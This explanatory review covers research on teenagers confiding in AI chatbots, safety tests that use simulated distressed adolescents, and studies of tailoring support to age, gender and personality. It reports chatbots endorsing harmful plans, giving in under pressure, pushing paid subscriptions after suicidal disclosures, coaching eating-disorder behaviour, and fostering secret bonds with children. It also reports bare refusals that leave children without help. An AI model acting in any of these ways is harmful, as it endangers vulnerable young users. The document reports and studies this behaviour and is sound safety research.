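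Adolescents are also still learning to handle conflict, set limits and see another person's point of view. The girl might learn something from asking her friends why they left her out, even if the conversation went badly. In a statement in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health*, Thao Ha and colleagues, including two high school students, warn that chatbots could interfere with this learning in two ways. According to Arizona State University's *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows*, adolescents could use chatbots instead of having difficult conversations ("relational displacement") or come to expect constant agreement from friends and partners ("maladaptive relational learning").

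It is well established that adolescents learn from relationships, but the harm from chatbots is still conjecture. In Robb and Mann's survey, 80% of companion users spent more time with friends than with companions, and only 6% spent less. Companions are therefore unlikely to be replacing friends on a wide scale, though these figures are little evidence about the lonely minority. Ha and colleagues also expect chatbots to help some adolescents who have less access to support, such as those who are disabled, LGBTQ or living in rural areas.

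The third part of the argument is that adolescents have a weaker sense that the chatbot is not a person. Kim and colleagues cite studies in which younger adolescents attributed more human qualities to chatbots than older ones did. Robb and Mann found that 27% of 13- and 14-year-olds trusted AI companions' advice, compared with 20% of those aged 15 to 17. In the 2026 Common Sense Media survey, only 35% of young people knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones. These findings do not show that adolescents believe a chatbot is a person, since someone can call a chatbot "humanlike" while knowing it is software. Kim and colleagues also did not compare adolescents' ratings with their parents'.

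Finally, adults may not find out that anything is wrong. There is good evidence of secrecy in the RAND survey and from Common Sense Media, which found that 53% of the young people who reported that a chatbot had shown or said something inappropriate had not told a trusted adult. In RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), the study's co-author Jonathan Cantor urges adults to start conversations about the subject. The idea that secrecy makes outcomes worse remains conjecture. Some of these adolescents might otherwise have told a parent, but others might have told nobody.

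Each part is plausible, but no study has followed adolescents through the whole sequence or compared them with adults using the same chatbot. The Washington Times (2026) reports that a National Academy of Medicine panel also considered adolescents especially vulnerable, but this was expert judgement, not a measurement of harm.

### Whether distress or chatbot use comes first

A cross-sectional survey collects answers from each person only once. Three hypothetical students who take one in February could give the same answers despite having different histories. One boy became depressed in October, when his parents separated, and started talking to a chatbot in November. A girl started using a chatbot in October, gradually saw less of her friends and was depressed by January. A third student is being bullied, which caused both the depression and the chatbot use. The Ontario figures could come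 from any mixture of such students.

Statistical adjustment does not settle whether chatbot use causes distress. The Ontario researchers adjusted for loneliness because lonely students may both feel worse and use AI more. But if chatbot use makes some students lonelier, and that loneliness distresses them, the adjustment hides part of the harm. Kamilla Bonnesen, who led the analysis, said the results do not mean that AI is causing the students' struggles.

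Researchers can learn more by questioning the same adolescents at least twice and estimating two equations:

later dependence on AI = *a* × earlier dependence + *b* × earlier distress

later distress = *c* × earlier distress + *d* × earlier dependence

*b* should be above zero if distress leads to dependence, and *d* should be above zero if dependence leads to distress. Nagata and colleagues describe one such study of Chinese adolescents, in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. The distressed adolescents seemed to become dependent partly because they used AI to escape their emotions and to feel connected.

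This is the best evidence on adolescents so far, and it suggests that distress usually comes first. It does not show that chatbots are harmless, because an average effect near zero could hide harm to a few adolescents and benefit to others. Dependence on AI is also different from asking for advice after a bad day. The 12-month study of adults by Folk and Dunn found signs of influence in both directions, so the direction may also vary with age or what researchers measure. Randomised trials could separate cause from effect, but the youth trials of therapy chatbots mostly tested scripted or retrieval-based products on people aged 15 and over.

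Ha's team is recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners for an 18-month study that will include data from their phones. The data could show whether adolescents contact friends less after they start confiding in a chatbot, or had already stopped contacting them.

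## How do chatbots treat adolescents in distress?

Researchers have mostly studied how chatbots treat distressed teenagers by posing as teenagers. In 2025 tests, general-purpose assistants usually responded sensibly when a fictional teenager described an emergency, but companion chatbots often did not. In one test, nearly all the chatbots supported a harmful plan that a fictional teenager presented as a way to feel better. Tests from 2026 suggest that models are safer when the user is identified as a child, but many apps that children use still fail in ordinary conversations.

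### Advice that suits an adult but not a 14-year-old

A reply that is reasonable for an adult can be harmful for a 14-year-old, because adolescents have fewer legal rights, depend on adults for care, and may find it harder to judge whether a suggestion is safe.

| What the user wants | If the user is an adult | If the user is 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement to drop out | May be taking a break from college that they can reverse | Usually has to attend school by law, and may struggle to catch up |
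| Approval for avoiding everyone | Can choose to spend a few weeks alone | Loses touch with the teachers and friends who might notice a problem |
| Help hiding a health problem from parents | Has an ordinary right to privacy | Usually needs a parent to arrange treatment, though some parents are the danger |
| Romantic or sexual role play | Can choose it | Cannot meaningfully consent, and may come to see such attention from adults as normal |
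| Tips for eating less | May be healthy and want to lose weight | Is still growing, and at an age when eating disorders often begin |

A user's age alone can change what a good reply is. *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (Cha, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 14-year-old who asks for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner. From an adult, this would be a simple shopping question. A chatbot that answers the 14-year-old with a list of gifts would pass a content filter, but it would be ignoring a sign of abuse.

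Practical advice can also assume abilities that a child lacks. In the same study, when a young user wanted to run away, one chatbot reply suggested finding somewhere with safe housing, food and support. A practitioner who works with children pointed out that many are far too young to know where that would be.

### Agreeing with harmful plans

*The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (Clark, 2025) tested whether chatbots would object to bad ideas. The ten chatbots were ChatGPT and Gemini, the companions Replika and Nomi, two therapist characters on Character.AI, and four chatbots marketed as therapeutic support. Clark posed as a 15-year-old girl with depression, a 16-year-old boy in a manic episode, and a 14-year-old boy in trouble with the law. In each role, he proposed two bad ideas, praised the chatbots for being supportive, and pressed them for a clear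 answer.

| Plan | Chatbots that endorsed it (of 10) |
|---|---|
| Stay in her bedroom for a month without human contact | 9 |
| Leave high school to start a street mission | 4 |
| Join her AI friends "in eternity" | 3 |
| Go on a date with a 24-year-old teacher | 3 |
| Take a knife to school for protection | 1 |
| Try cocaine | 0 |

Clark reports that the chatbots endorsed 19 of 60 proposals (32%), although his figures for the individual plans add up to 20. The total depends heavily on the plan to spend a month in the bedroom. Without it, the chatbots endorsed 11 of 50 proposals (22%). Six chatbots endorsed only one plan each, and at least five of these chatbots must have endorsed the bedroom plan.

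The girl had stopped her medication, therapy and schooling, and a month of isolation would have kept her away from anyone who might see her getting worse. Isolation might have seemed helpful because she said that her urges to harm herself eased when she was alone. Some chatbots offered to write a letter persuading her parents.

The chatbots firmly opposed drugs and explicit self-harm, and nearly all opposed the knife. They had more trouble when the danger came from the teenager's situation. The three that supported the girl's wish for "eternity" may not have recognised it as a euphemism for suicide. Those that approved of the boy's date with the teacher warned him about the imbalance of power, but six of the ten chatbots never suggested that he tell another adult.

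Clark played every teenager and scored every answer himself. He did not repeat the test with adult users, so his results do not show that chatbots are more agreeable with adolescents. He pressed the chatbots for answers, but a determined teenager might do the same. Several chatbots raised concerns at first and then gave way.

### Emergencies on companion chatbots and general-purpose assistants

In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) tested 25 of the most visited chatbots, 15 companions and ten general-purpose assistants. One researcher played three teenagers, adapted from medical teaching cases, who needed help with suicidal thoughts, a sexual assault and substance use. Two paediatricians then rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

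| Replies that… | General-purpose assistants (30 conversations) | Companion chatbots (45 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| were clinically appropriate | 83.3% | 22.2% |
| were empathetic | 93.3% | 42.2% |
| were easy to understand | 96.7% | 71.1% |
| recognised the need for further care | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| named a specific resource | 73.3% | 11.1% |

Companion chatbots' low empathy score is striking because these products offer friendship. They identified a teenager's need for further care in 18 conversations but named a specific resource in only five.

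The three conversations with each chatbot are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than 75 independent conversations would provide, but the gap is still too large to dismiss. Ryan Brewster told Science News that it was hard to generalize about quality because the researchers had not compared the chatbots with clinicians (*As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*).

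An older study, *Evaluating Generative AI Psychotherapy Chatbots Used by Youth* (Sobowale, Humphrey and Zhao, 2025), covers the companion platforms in more detail. Between August and October 2024, the researchers played a high school student with social anxiety and a college student with depression in conversations with five chatbots: Replika, Snapchat's My AI, and the most popular therapist characters on Character.AI, PolyBuzz and CHAI. They rated each chatbot on a 41-item scale.

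The chatbots earned 89% of the available points for avoiding harmful statements, but only 39% for monitoring and responding to risk. CHAI's character was romantically suggestive. When the user mentioned suicidal thoughts, CHAI asked for a paid subscription to discuss them further. Replika also promoted a subscription immediately after the user mentioned such thoughts. My AI offered mental health resources so often, even for mild symptoms, that the researchers found it off-putting.

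### Teen accounts and long conversations

Some companies offer teenagers accounts with extra protections. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) describes tests of such accounts on ChatGPT with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta AI with Llama 4. The testers also used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had no teenage version because Anthropic requires users to be adults. Psychiatrists at Stanford's Brainstorm lab helped design and judge the conversations, which covered anxiety, eating disorders, psychosis and other conditions.

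All four assistants usually did well when a tester made one clear statement about suicide or self-harm. They expressed concern, gave a crisis line and encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult. Their replies were much worse in longer conversations with less obvious warning signs. For example, Gemini twice urged a user who had not slept for two days to rest, but when the user then said they were "on top of the world", it praised their energy and started planning their exam revision.

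Gemini gave tips on eating smaller portions to a user with signs of an eating disorder. When the user complained that a sister had noticed their trips to the bathroom after meals, Gemini called the sister's comments unreasonable and suggested ways to shut down the conversation.

The assistants' responses varied. When an overwhelmed student wanted to leave school for a term, Meta AI called the break manageable and asked where the student would go first. Claude linked the plan to other impulsive decisions and urged the student to talk to a counsellor or parent. Common Sense Media rated Claude the best of the four and Meta AI the worst, but considered none of them safe for supporting teenagers. It published excerpts and general judgements instead of failure rates, so readers cannot tell how large the differences were.

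Length may not have caused the decline in long conversations, because the short tests used explicit statements while the long ones used hints that emerged gradually. A better test would make the same explicit statement at the start of one conversation and late in another.

*SAFE-Teen* (November 2026) describes a way to separate such causes. Clinicians write a scenario, and the researchers keep its details fixed while changing one aspect of the simulated teenager's behaviour. In one set of variants, the teenager either accepts the chatbot's refusal, asks again in different words or uses emotional pressure. Comparing these variants would show how much the pressure contributes to failures like those in Clark's test.

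Two companies disputed the assessment in *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Klein, 2025). Meta said the tests came before important safety updates. OpenAI said the tests did not reflect its full safeguards, including local crisis lines, reminders to take breaks and notifications to parents about acute distress. Anthropic and Google did not respond.

OpenAI has a point, because Common Sense Media did not evaluate parental notifications. But a notification can only help if the system detects the distress, and the main problem is that chatbots miss hints of it. The testers also used OpenAI's guidelines of 27 October 2025 and found that the clearest change was more frequent advice to talk to a trusted adult.

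### Tests from 2026

The newer tests use different scenarios from those of 2025, so they cannot show exactly how much the chatbots have improved. They do show how models respond when told the user's age. apgard ai's *Introducing the apgard Benchmark for Youth Mental Wellbeing* reports a test, supported by the Safe Online fund, of 18 models on 1,380 scenarios involving disordered eating, self-injury, suicide and other distress. Each model ran both in its default state and with instructions saying the user was a child.

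Every model scored higher when the user was identified as a child, with the largest gains for suicide and general distress. Scores stayed low for some requests, such as those for help hiding signs of self-injury or questions about it that seemed to come from curiosity. In many failures, the model's first reply was caring and cautious, but it gradually adopted the child's view of the problem. Clark likewise observed that some chatbots objected and then gave in.

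Twenty-four clinicians and youth safety experts reviewed the method, but no young people checked whether the simulated messages sounded real. apgard ai acknowledges that the messages for ages seven to nine need the most work. Four models served as judges, but only one judge scored each tested model, so a model could rank lower because its judge was stricter.

The benchmark uses software from KORA, a child-safety testing project that has also examined finished apps. KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* describes 1,144 conversations between simulated children and 11 apps on their default settings. A model judge failed 47% of them. Seven apps coached a child on getting closer to a man in his twenties. Character.AI, which had announced in October 2025 that it would ban minors, promised a lonely 10-year-old a secret bond that would never end. Meta AI gave a teenager with anorexia the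 number of a helpline that closed in 2023. A test that only checked whether the reply included a phone number would have passed it.

The 47% covers 26 risks, including hate speech and privacy, so it is not a failure rate for emotional support. If KORA divided the conversations evenly, each app had only

1,144 / (11 × 26) = 4

conversations about each risk. The overall pattern is therefore more reliable than an app's result on any one risk. Results also vary widely between models. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar and colleagues, 2026), another child-safety test, found failure rates from 2% to 58% across seven leading models.

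Products made for mental health were not necessarily safer. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026) tested five such apps between January and April 2026, in more than 3,100 exchanges using accounts for children aged 8 to 15. It rated the consumer version of Wysa an unacceptable risk, partly because the app missed psychiatric emergencies and had no person to step in. Wysa's chief executive, Jo Aggarwal, replied that the free app is a self-help tool for adults, according to Hoodline's *Seattle parents sound alarm as teen therapy bots go off the rails* (2026). However, Wysa's terms allow users from the age of 13.

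Two apps that schools provide did much better because people were involved. On Sonar, AI suggests replies, but trained coaches send every message. Alongside uses a chatbot but alerts school staff to danger. In simulated crises on both apps, someone contacted the child's guardian and school within 15 minutes. But Alongside's software rated one disclosure of suicidal thoughts as no risk, so a busy counsellor could have overlooked it. Companies whose products the institute evaluates provide some of its funding, though Common Sense Media says they have no influence on the results.

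### What child-safety experts thought of the replies

Most of these tests assume that researchers know what a good reply looks like. In interviews in July and August 2025, Cha and colleagues sought the views of 19 US social workers, therapists and other practitioners who work with vulnerable young people. Each practitioner saw two or three of 12 invented scenarios, with two real replies per scenario from models that the comparison website LMArena had selected at random.

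The practitioners disliked refusals that offered no other help. These leave the child with the same problem and one fewer place to seek support, though benchmarks may count them as safe. One practitioner said that a child who has always felt alone could learn from a refusal that "you can never reach out for any type of support." The practitioners preferred replies that acknowledged the child's feelings, explained the risk and directed them to a person who could help. Many also wanted the chatbot to ask questions before giving advice.

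Even an accurate referral could discourage a child from seeking help. A teenager who does not see a relationship as abusive is unlikely to call a sexual assault helpline. Telling a child that school staff must report abuse is honest, but one practitioner thought it would frighten most children out of asking for help. The practitioners did not always make clear whether a chatbot should leave out such information or word it more gently.

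They disagreed more deeply about the chatbot's role. Most wanted it to offer basic empathy and refer children to human support. One thought a specialised service, not ChatGPT, should handle all of these conversations. Others accepted that children would use chatbots anyway, or thought some help was better than none, and were open to a chatbot suggesting ways to cope in the moment, such as slow breathing.

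Common Sense Media wants chatbots to send a distressed teenager to a trusted adult rather than invite further conversation, and it criticises one chatbot for offering to stay while the user worked out whom to contact. *Conversational AI and young people's mental health* (Schleider and Morris, 2026) argues that refusals and crisis referrals may protect developers while failing to meet adolescents' immediate needs. It also opposes open-ended therapy from untested chatbots and says general-purpose chatbots should guide young people to evidence-based support.

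For adolescents, as for adults in crisis, the better default seems to be for the chatbot to refer them to help early and keep talking with them, especially when the teenager has no safe adult to turn to. None of these studies followed real adolescents to see whether they told anyone about their distress.

Choosing which adult to suggest is difficult. In one scenario, a reply told a child to speak to their mother. One practitioner endorsed the suggestion, while another thought it could be very dangerous in the circumstances. A chatbot cannot tell from a single message whether such a suggestion is safe, but it can first ask whether there is an adult the child feels safe with.

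## Would support tailored to age, gender or personality work better?

People differ in the support they like, and a chatbot that adjusts to them may please them more. The studies of tailored chatbots did not measure whether tailoring also leaves distressed people better off. Researchers have measured this in psychotherapy, where personalised treatment works slightly better than standard treatment. There is more reason to adjust a reply to the user's situation, or to what they ask for, than to their gender or personality. A child's age is a special case because it affects which replies are safe.

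### Why one style will not suit everyone

Suppose three people tell a chatbot that they have failed a driving test. The first wants sympathy, the second wants to know how to stop stalling at junctions, and the third wants to chat about something else until the embarrassment fades. A sympathetic reply would suit only the first.

Training on ratings tends to produce a single default style. If 60% of raters prefer sympathy to advice, a reward model with no information about the raters will score sympathy higher, and training will push the chatbot towards sympathy with everyone, including the 40% who would rather have advice. A reward model that also received information about the user could score the same reply differently for different people.

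It is hard to decide what *u* should contain. It could be the person's age, gender or personality, or what they say they want today. The same person may want different things on different days. In the four-week ChatGPT trial, among people assigned to personal topics, Shi and colleagues classed an average of only 43.1% of conversations as emotional support.

What counts as working better also matters. A user may prefer a tailored reply, feel that it shows more empathy, or be better off afterwards, and these do not always go together. The woman with OCD who kept asking about her front door would probably prefer constant reassurance and find it more caring, but it would not help her. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) cites a large randomised trial in which up to 79% of participants followed a language model's advice after a 20-minute conversation.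 Two to three weeks later, the advice had produced no measurable gain in well-being.

### Four ways to tailor a reply

The simplest way to tailor support is to let users write instructions, such as "don't give me advice unless I ask". The application adds these to the text that the model receives before each reply. Users can also adjust sliders. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), 60 participants set a chatbot's personality on eight dimensions for tasks such as talking through a stressful period or a nightmare. Each slider had five positions with written definitions, and the software sent the current settings to the model with every message. This allows 5⁸, or 390,625, combinations, far too many for a developer to check one by one.

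An application can also store a profile of the user and add it to every new conversation. The profile might record that the user is 68, lives alone and dislikes long replies. The user doesn't have to repeat these details, but they can go out of date.

Alternatively, a model can infer the user's traits from their messages and choose a style to match. This takes no effort from the user, who may not know it is happening.

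Finally, developers can train the model on examples of good replies for each kind of user instead of giving it instructions. This requires many examples for each kind of user, which is one reason researchers generate support conversations between invented people.

Many health researchers mean more by tailoring than changing a chatbot's tone. *Personalization strategies in digital mental health interventions* (2023), a review of 94 digital programmes for depression, defines personalisation as planned differences in a programme's therapeutic elements or structure. This would include giving one person sleep exercises and another a plan for seeing friends, but not giving both the same exercises in different tones.

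### From detected traits to a changed reply

One system, tested in simulations in 2026, infers personality from text. It uses the Big Five, the personality traits that psychologists most often measure. After each message, GPT-4 reads the conversation so far and marks each trait as high or low, or as unclear if the model's confidence doesn't pass a set threshold. The software then looks up an instruction for each trait it has identified.

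| Trait | Instruction if high | Instruction if low |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | Reinforce the user's confidence | Offer extra comfort and acknowledge worries |
| Openness | Invite the user to explore new ideas | Keep to familiar topics |
| Extraversion | Be energetic and sociable | Be calm and leave room to reflect |
| Agreeableness | Be warm and collaborative | Be neutral and matter-of-fact |
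| Conscientiousness | Give organised, structured guidance | Be flexible and relaxed |

Suppose a student writes that she has dreaded an exam for weeks and is avoiding her flatmates because they wear her out. The system might rate her as low in emotional stability and extraversion and mark the other traits as unclear. It would then prompt the model to acknowledge her worries, offer extra comfort and keep a calm tone. While a standard chatbot might cheerfully suggest a study group, the adapted one might say that weeks of dread are exhausting and ask which part of the exam worries her most.

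If two instructions conflict, comfort takes priority over stimulation. The developers based the instructions on a theory that links personality to people's needs for security, stimulation and closeness. They have not tested whether people with these traits do better with these replies.

### Personality

The developers compared ten adapted conversations with ten standard ones, each containing six exchanges. The simulated users were extreme, with every trait high or every trait low. A model judge rated all 60 adapted replies as meeting the user's personality needs, compared with five of the 60 standard replies. This is unsurprising, since only the adapted chatbot had instructions about personality. With more realistic mixtures of traits, the system identified only 58.1% of them correctly and usually marked the rest as unclear. The adapted replies still scored higher, but by less.

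Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *From Personas to Talks*, gave three small models from 2024 a real support conversation and had them write a follow-up, either with or without scores for the user's personality and communication style. With the scores, GPT-4o mini asked more questions (27.2% of the supporter's moves, up from 16.5%) and gave more reassurance (29.7%, up from 21.1%). It also told fewer stories about itself (2.6%, down from 10.6%), which is an improvement because a chatbot has no personal experiences to share. Claude 3.5 Haiku changed in the same directions, while Llama 3.1 8B changed much less.

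Ten students then compared 50 pairs of conversations. They preferred the version with personality scores in 39% of cases and the other version in 34%, and called the rest ties. Even if every student judged every pair independently, giving 500 judgements, the difference in standard errors would be only

(195 − 170) / √(195 + 170) ≈ 1.3

so chance could easily explain it. Wu and colleagues also compared having a profile with having none. To show that matching matters, they would have needed conversations written with the wrong profile too.

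The simulated help-seekers seemed more emotional and less outgoing than their assigned profiles, probably because they were discussing a problem. A system that infers personality from someone's messages could likewise mistake temporary distress for a lasting trait.

The best evidence from real people is about persuasion rather than comfort. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) reports three experiments with 618 Chinese adults, in which GPT-4 wrote pairs of messages for people high or low in a trait. In the first experiment, which covered flu vaccination and smartwatches, matching the message to the reader's personality worked for only one of four combinations of topic and trait. GPT-4 had changed the content of the messages as well as their style. In its smartwatch message for people high in openness, it described the watch as "a timepiece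 of art" and gave little space to practical functions such as health monitoring.

When the researchers made both versions cover the same main points, matching had small to medium effects across most topics and traits (*d* between about 0.3 and 0.7). Keeping the main points the same also makes sense for emotional support, where a change of style should never remove a referral or a question about safety.

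A matching effect doesn't necessarily mean that each group should get its own message. With the main points fixed, participants on average preferred the vaccination message written for people low in openness, by about 0.42 standard deviations. People high and low in openness differed by about 0.4. If the two groups were equal in size, the average preference of those high in openness was roughly

−0.42 + 0.4 / 2 = −0.22

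where a negative number favours the low-openness message. Even the people high in openness therefore tended to prefer the message written for the other group, just less strongly. Xu and colleagues found that many topics have a style that suits almost everyone. Grief may have one too, in which case a good general reply could beat a personalised one.

### Age

Amat-Lefort and colleagues surveyed people in seven countries and analysed the answers of 1,343 who had used a chatbot for emotional support. They estimated how users' ratings of a chatbot's personalisation, privacy and humanlikeness related to their trust in it and the benefits they saw, and how that trust and those benefits related to how often they used it. Each number below is roughly how much the second rating in each pair rose for each extra point on the first.

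| Link | Under 35 | 35–44 | 45 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalisation and perceived benefits | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Humanlikeness and trust | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Privacy and trust | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Trust and frequency of use | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.17 (not significant) |
| Perceived benefits and frequency of use | 0.74 | 0.35 | 1.18 |

Personalisation was less closely linked to perceived benefits among people aged 45 and over, whose use depended mainly on whether they found the chatbot helpful. This gives little support to the idea that older people especially need a tailored chatbot. But 84% of this group were under 65, so the results provide little evidence about the isolated older people for whom a companion might matter most.

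The survey cannot show that personalisation caused any of these ratings. People who like a chatbot tend to rate everything about it favourably, and the ratings for personalisation and benefits were very closely related (about 0.8, where 1 would mean indistinguishable). The researchers did not measure whether anyone's well-being improved.

Only two respondents were under 18, and the case for tailoring is different for children. A reply that suits an adult can endanger a 14-year-old, which is a good reason to adjust a chatbot's safety rules to a child's age. There is less reason to give adolescents a friend-like style. Most adolescents in the experiment by Kim and colleagues preferred that style, but their preference doesn't show that it would help them.

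### Gender

The idea that women want comfort from a machine and men want solutions goes back to research from the 1990s, according to *Personalizing Emotion-aware Conversational Agents?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025). The paper's own experiment tested how people respond when a voice assistant sounds sad, angry or afraid, not whether this idea is true.

A more direct test found no clear gender difference in which replies people preferred. In *How Would You Like Your AI to Respond?*, Huang, Xu and Hong (2026) showed 25 men and 26 women 12 situations, including a promotion, a break-up and a death. For each, participants chose among three prepared replies of similar length: unemotional, moderately emotional and deeply emotional. Preferences varied significantly with the situation (*p* = 0.002) but not with gender (*p* = 0.156).

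That doesn't rule out a gender difference. The published test statistic for gender, *F* = 2.08, corresponds to a gap between men and women of about

*d* = √2.08 × √(1/25 + 1/26) ≈ 0.4

which would be worth knowing about if it were real. With so few people, the study could reliably detect only a gap of about 0.8. The evidence on situations has limits too. Participants chose deep emotion more often for a promotion and moderate emotion more often for regret over past mistakes, but no difference between two particular situations remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

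Moderate and deep replies had almost the same average satisfaction rating (7.98 and 7.96), but opinions of the deep ones varied much more, so a moderate reply is a safer default when nothing is known about the user. After a session of about 55 minutes, 23 of the 51 participants favoured a different style from the one they had named at the start, so a profile based on their initial preference would already have been wrong for nearly half of them.

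In the trust survey, only two of the ten links differed between men and women. Among women, privacy was more closely linked to trust (0.52, against 0.37 among men) and humanlikeness to perceived benefits (0.23 against 0.11). The paper reports 660 men and 681 women in one place and the reverse in another, so the labels on these results may be swapped. Both sexes trusted a chatbot more when they thought it was private, so a company could improve privacy for everyone without asking users their gender.

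### The chatbots people built for themselves

Many people who can design their own support ask for several kinds. In *Customizing Emotional Support*, Zheng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave 22 lonely adults in China access to a website called ChatLab for seven to ten days. Participants described themselves and the character they wanted, and the site combined their answers into instructions for a GPT model. They could also choose from 70 voices and 77 emoji avatars. They created 118 characters, between one and 13 each.

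Many characters offered comfort, such as a beloved dog or an old school friend, but others served different purposes. One student practised talking to a simulated PhD supervisor, and a man told a simulated ex-partner about regrets he had never expressed. Some participants consulted philosophers about the meaning of life, spoke to a version of themselves, or asked for a psychologist. The same student also created a friend, a panda and a small daughter who cheered her up when she was lonely. Her age, gender and personality were the same throughout, so a fixed profile could not have predicted which character she wanted.

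Several participants asked for more candour and stronger emotion. One told the chatbot not to offer comforting words, and another wanted it to swear and vent with her. The models often stayed too calm and polite, which disappointed people but occasionally helped. A woman whose family had favoured sons asked the chatbot to play a mother who did the same, while she played the son. The simulated mother kept treating her daughters fairly, and the woman said this gave her a different kind of comfort.

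Some participants also wanted the chatbot to detect their mood, or to learn about them from social media, their location or a fitness tracker. Some wanted to delete conversations about bad times, others wanted to keep everything, and one wanted to block certain memories and restore them later. Several found it hard to describe a character from scratch and asked for an assistant to guide them.

The number of characters partly reflects the study's design, since the researchers encouraged people to experiment and sent daily reminders. Some participants still rarely customised the chatbot, including one man who used it without customisation for 38 of his 46 exchanges. Zheng and colleagues did not test whether the characters improved anyone's well-being. They screened out people who reported a diagnosis or treatment for a mental health condition, although one participant later described diagnosed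 depression and another an eating disorder.

A chatbot could get much of the benefit of customisation by asking "Do you want advice, or would you rather just talk?" This doesn't require a profile of the user, who can answer differently the next day. But the answer only shows what the user wants, so the chatbot would still have to notice when asking for reassurance had become part of the user's problem.

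### A benchmark from psychotherapy

Therapists have tailored treatment for much longer. Nye, Delgadillo and Barkham (2023), in *Efficacy of personalized psychological interventions*, reviewed 17 randomised trials with 7,617 participants. *The efficacy of personalized psychological interventions in adolescents* reports that personalised treatment beat standard treatment by 0.22 standard deviations, and that eight of the 14 trials comparing the two favoured it. If outcomes are normally distributed, a randomly chosen patient with personalised treatment would do better than one with standard treatment about 56% of the time.

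The same review found a much larger effect, 0.89, when it compared personalised treatment with passive control groups. That figure includes the benefit of having treatment at all, so companies should not quote it as the benefit of tailoring.

Personalisation may also help in programmes that try to improve social support for people with severe mental illness. *Can social support be improved in people with a severe mental illness?* found an effect of 0.35 for personalised programmes and 0.09 for generic ones. But only two studies tested personalised programmes, and they may have differed from the others in many ways.

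An effect of 0.22 would be valuable if the support cost little and reached millions of people. A chatbot that changes only its tone would probably have a smaller effect, because personalising therapy can mean choosing a different treatment. A chatbot that chose different exercises for a person with panic attacks and a person who had stopped going out would be closer to what these trials tested.

### What researchers have tested with people in distress

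| Research | Who took part | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Personality simulation, 2026 | Simulated users only | A model judge's view of the replies |
| Wu and colleagues | Students reading artificial conversations | Preference and how comforting the replies seemed |
| Xu and colleagues | Adults reporting no psychiatric history | Preference between persuasive messages |
| Huang and colleagues | Adults imagining situations | Preference and satisfaction |
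| Amat-Lefort and colleagues | People who had used chatbots for support | Trust, perceived humanlikeness (including empathy) and use |
| Zheng and colleagues | Lonely adults with current emotional struggles | What they built and said they wanted |
| Nye and colleagues | People in trials of psychological therapy | Mental health, but without a tailored chatbot |

Among the chatbot studies, only the ChatLab study deliberately recruited people who were struggling at the time and let them use a tailored chatbot, but it had no comparison group. The therapy trials measured mental health, but they cannot show whether a language model would have the same effect.

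A direct test would randomly assign distressed volunteers to a standard chatbot, one matched to their traits, one matched to someone else's traits, or one that asks what they want. All four would need the same safety rules. The group with someone else's profile is important because any profile might make replies more detailed, and only a difference between the right and wrong profiles would show that matching itself helps. Researchers would ask which replies people preferred and how understood they felt, then measure their symptoms and contact with other people some weeks later. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in psychotherapy, they would need about

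16 / 0.22² ≈ 330

people in each group, or more than 1,300 in total.

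## What can go wrong when a chatbot tailors its support?

A chatbot that tailors its support can rely on a stereotype or a wrong guess, require private information, and agree with the user too readily. Researchers have found that models with a profile of the user can use stereotyped wording and agree more. But ignoring the user's circumstances is also risky, because advice that suits most people can harm someone vulnerable. The best compromise is to adapt the content of a reply to the person's current risk and needs, and to let gender or personality affect only the tone, if they affect the reply at all.

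### The same experience from different people

Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, tested whether models reply differently to the same emotional experience when the user's background changes. They paired each of 300 short accounts, which people had written for an earlier survey of emotions, with 315 user profiles. The profiles combined six age groups, four genders and eight cultural regions, any of which could be left out (7 × 5 × 9 = 315). In April and May 2025, they gave these pairs to GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 70B, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

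Each model named the emotion in the account and, in a separate task, wrote a reply. Software scored the replies from 0 to 2 on emotional reaction (such as concern), on understanding, and on exploration, which means asking about feelings the person had not mentioned. The effect of a trait *a* is the average difference it made:

τ(*a*) = average of (score with *a* − score with no trait)

The largest changes were in exploration, when the profile gave only a cultural region.

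| Region in the profile | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking | −0.07 | +0.07 | −0.16 | +0.01 |
| Protestant Europe | −0.44 | −0.32 | −0.51 | −0.09 |
| African-Islamic | −0.68 | −0.61 | −0.62 | −0.20 |
| Confucian (much of East Asia) | −0.84 | −0.61 | −0.71 | −0.23 |

Age made less difference than culture. Llama expressed more concern for users under 18 (+0.18) and explored less with those aged 55 and over (−0.21). Gender probably mattered least, changing Llama's scores by less than 0.1. The labels for gender and culture are probably swapped in the paper's summary table, since the detailed results for culture match the much larger range listed under gender. When a profile combined all three traits, many of the changes shrank and a few reversed.

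Llama was also more likely to use "filial" and "piety" with Confucian users, "dude" and "mate" with men, and "routines" with middle-aged people.

The researchers told the models to base their replies on the user's "description and identity", so these models may tailor less without that instruction. No human readers rated the replies.

### When a difference is a stereotype

Some differences in support are appropriate. Suppose a 15-year-old girl and a 40-year-old man both write that their father hit them. The chatbot should ask the girl whether she is safe at home tonight and which other adult she trusts, because she probably lives with her father and cannot simply leave. The man may need different advice.

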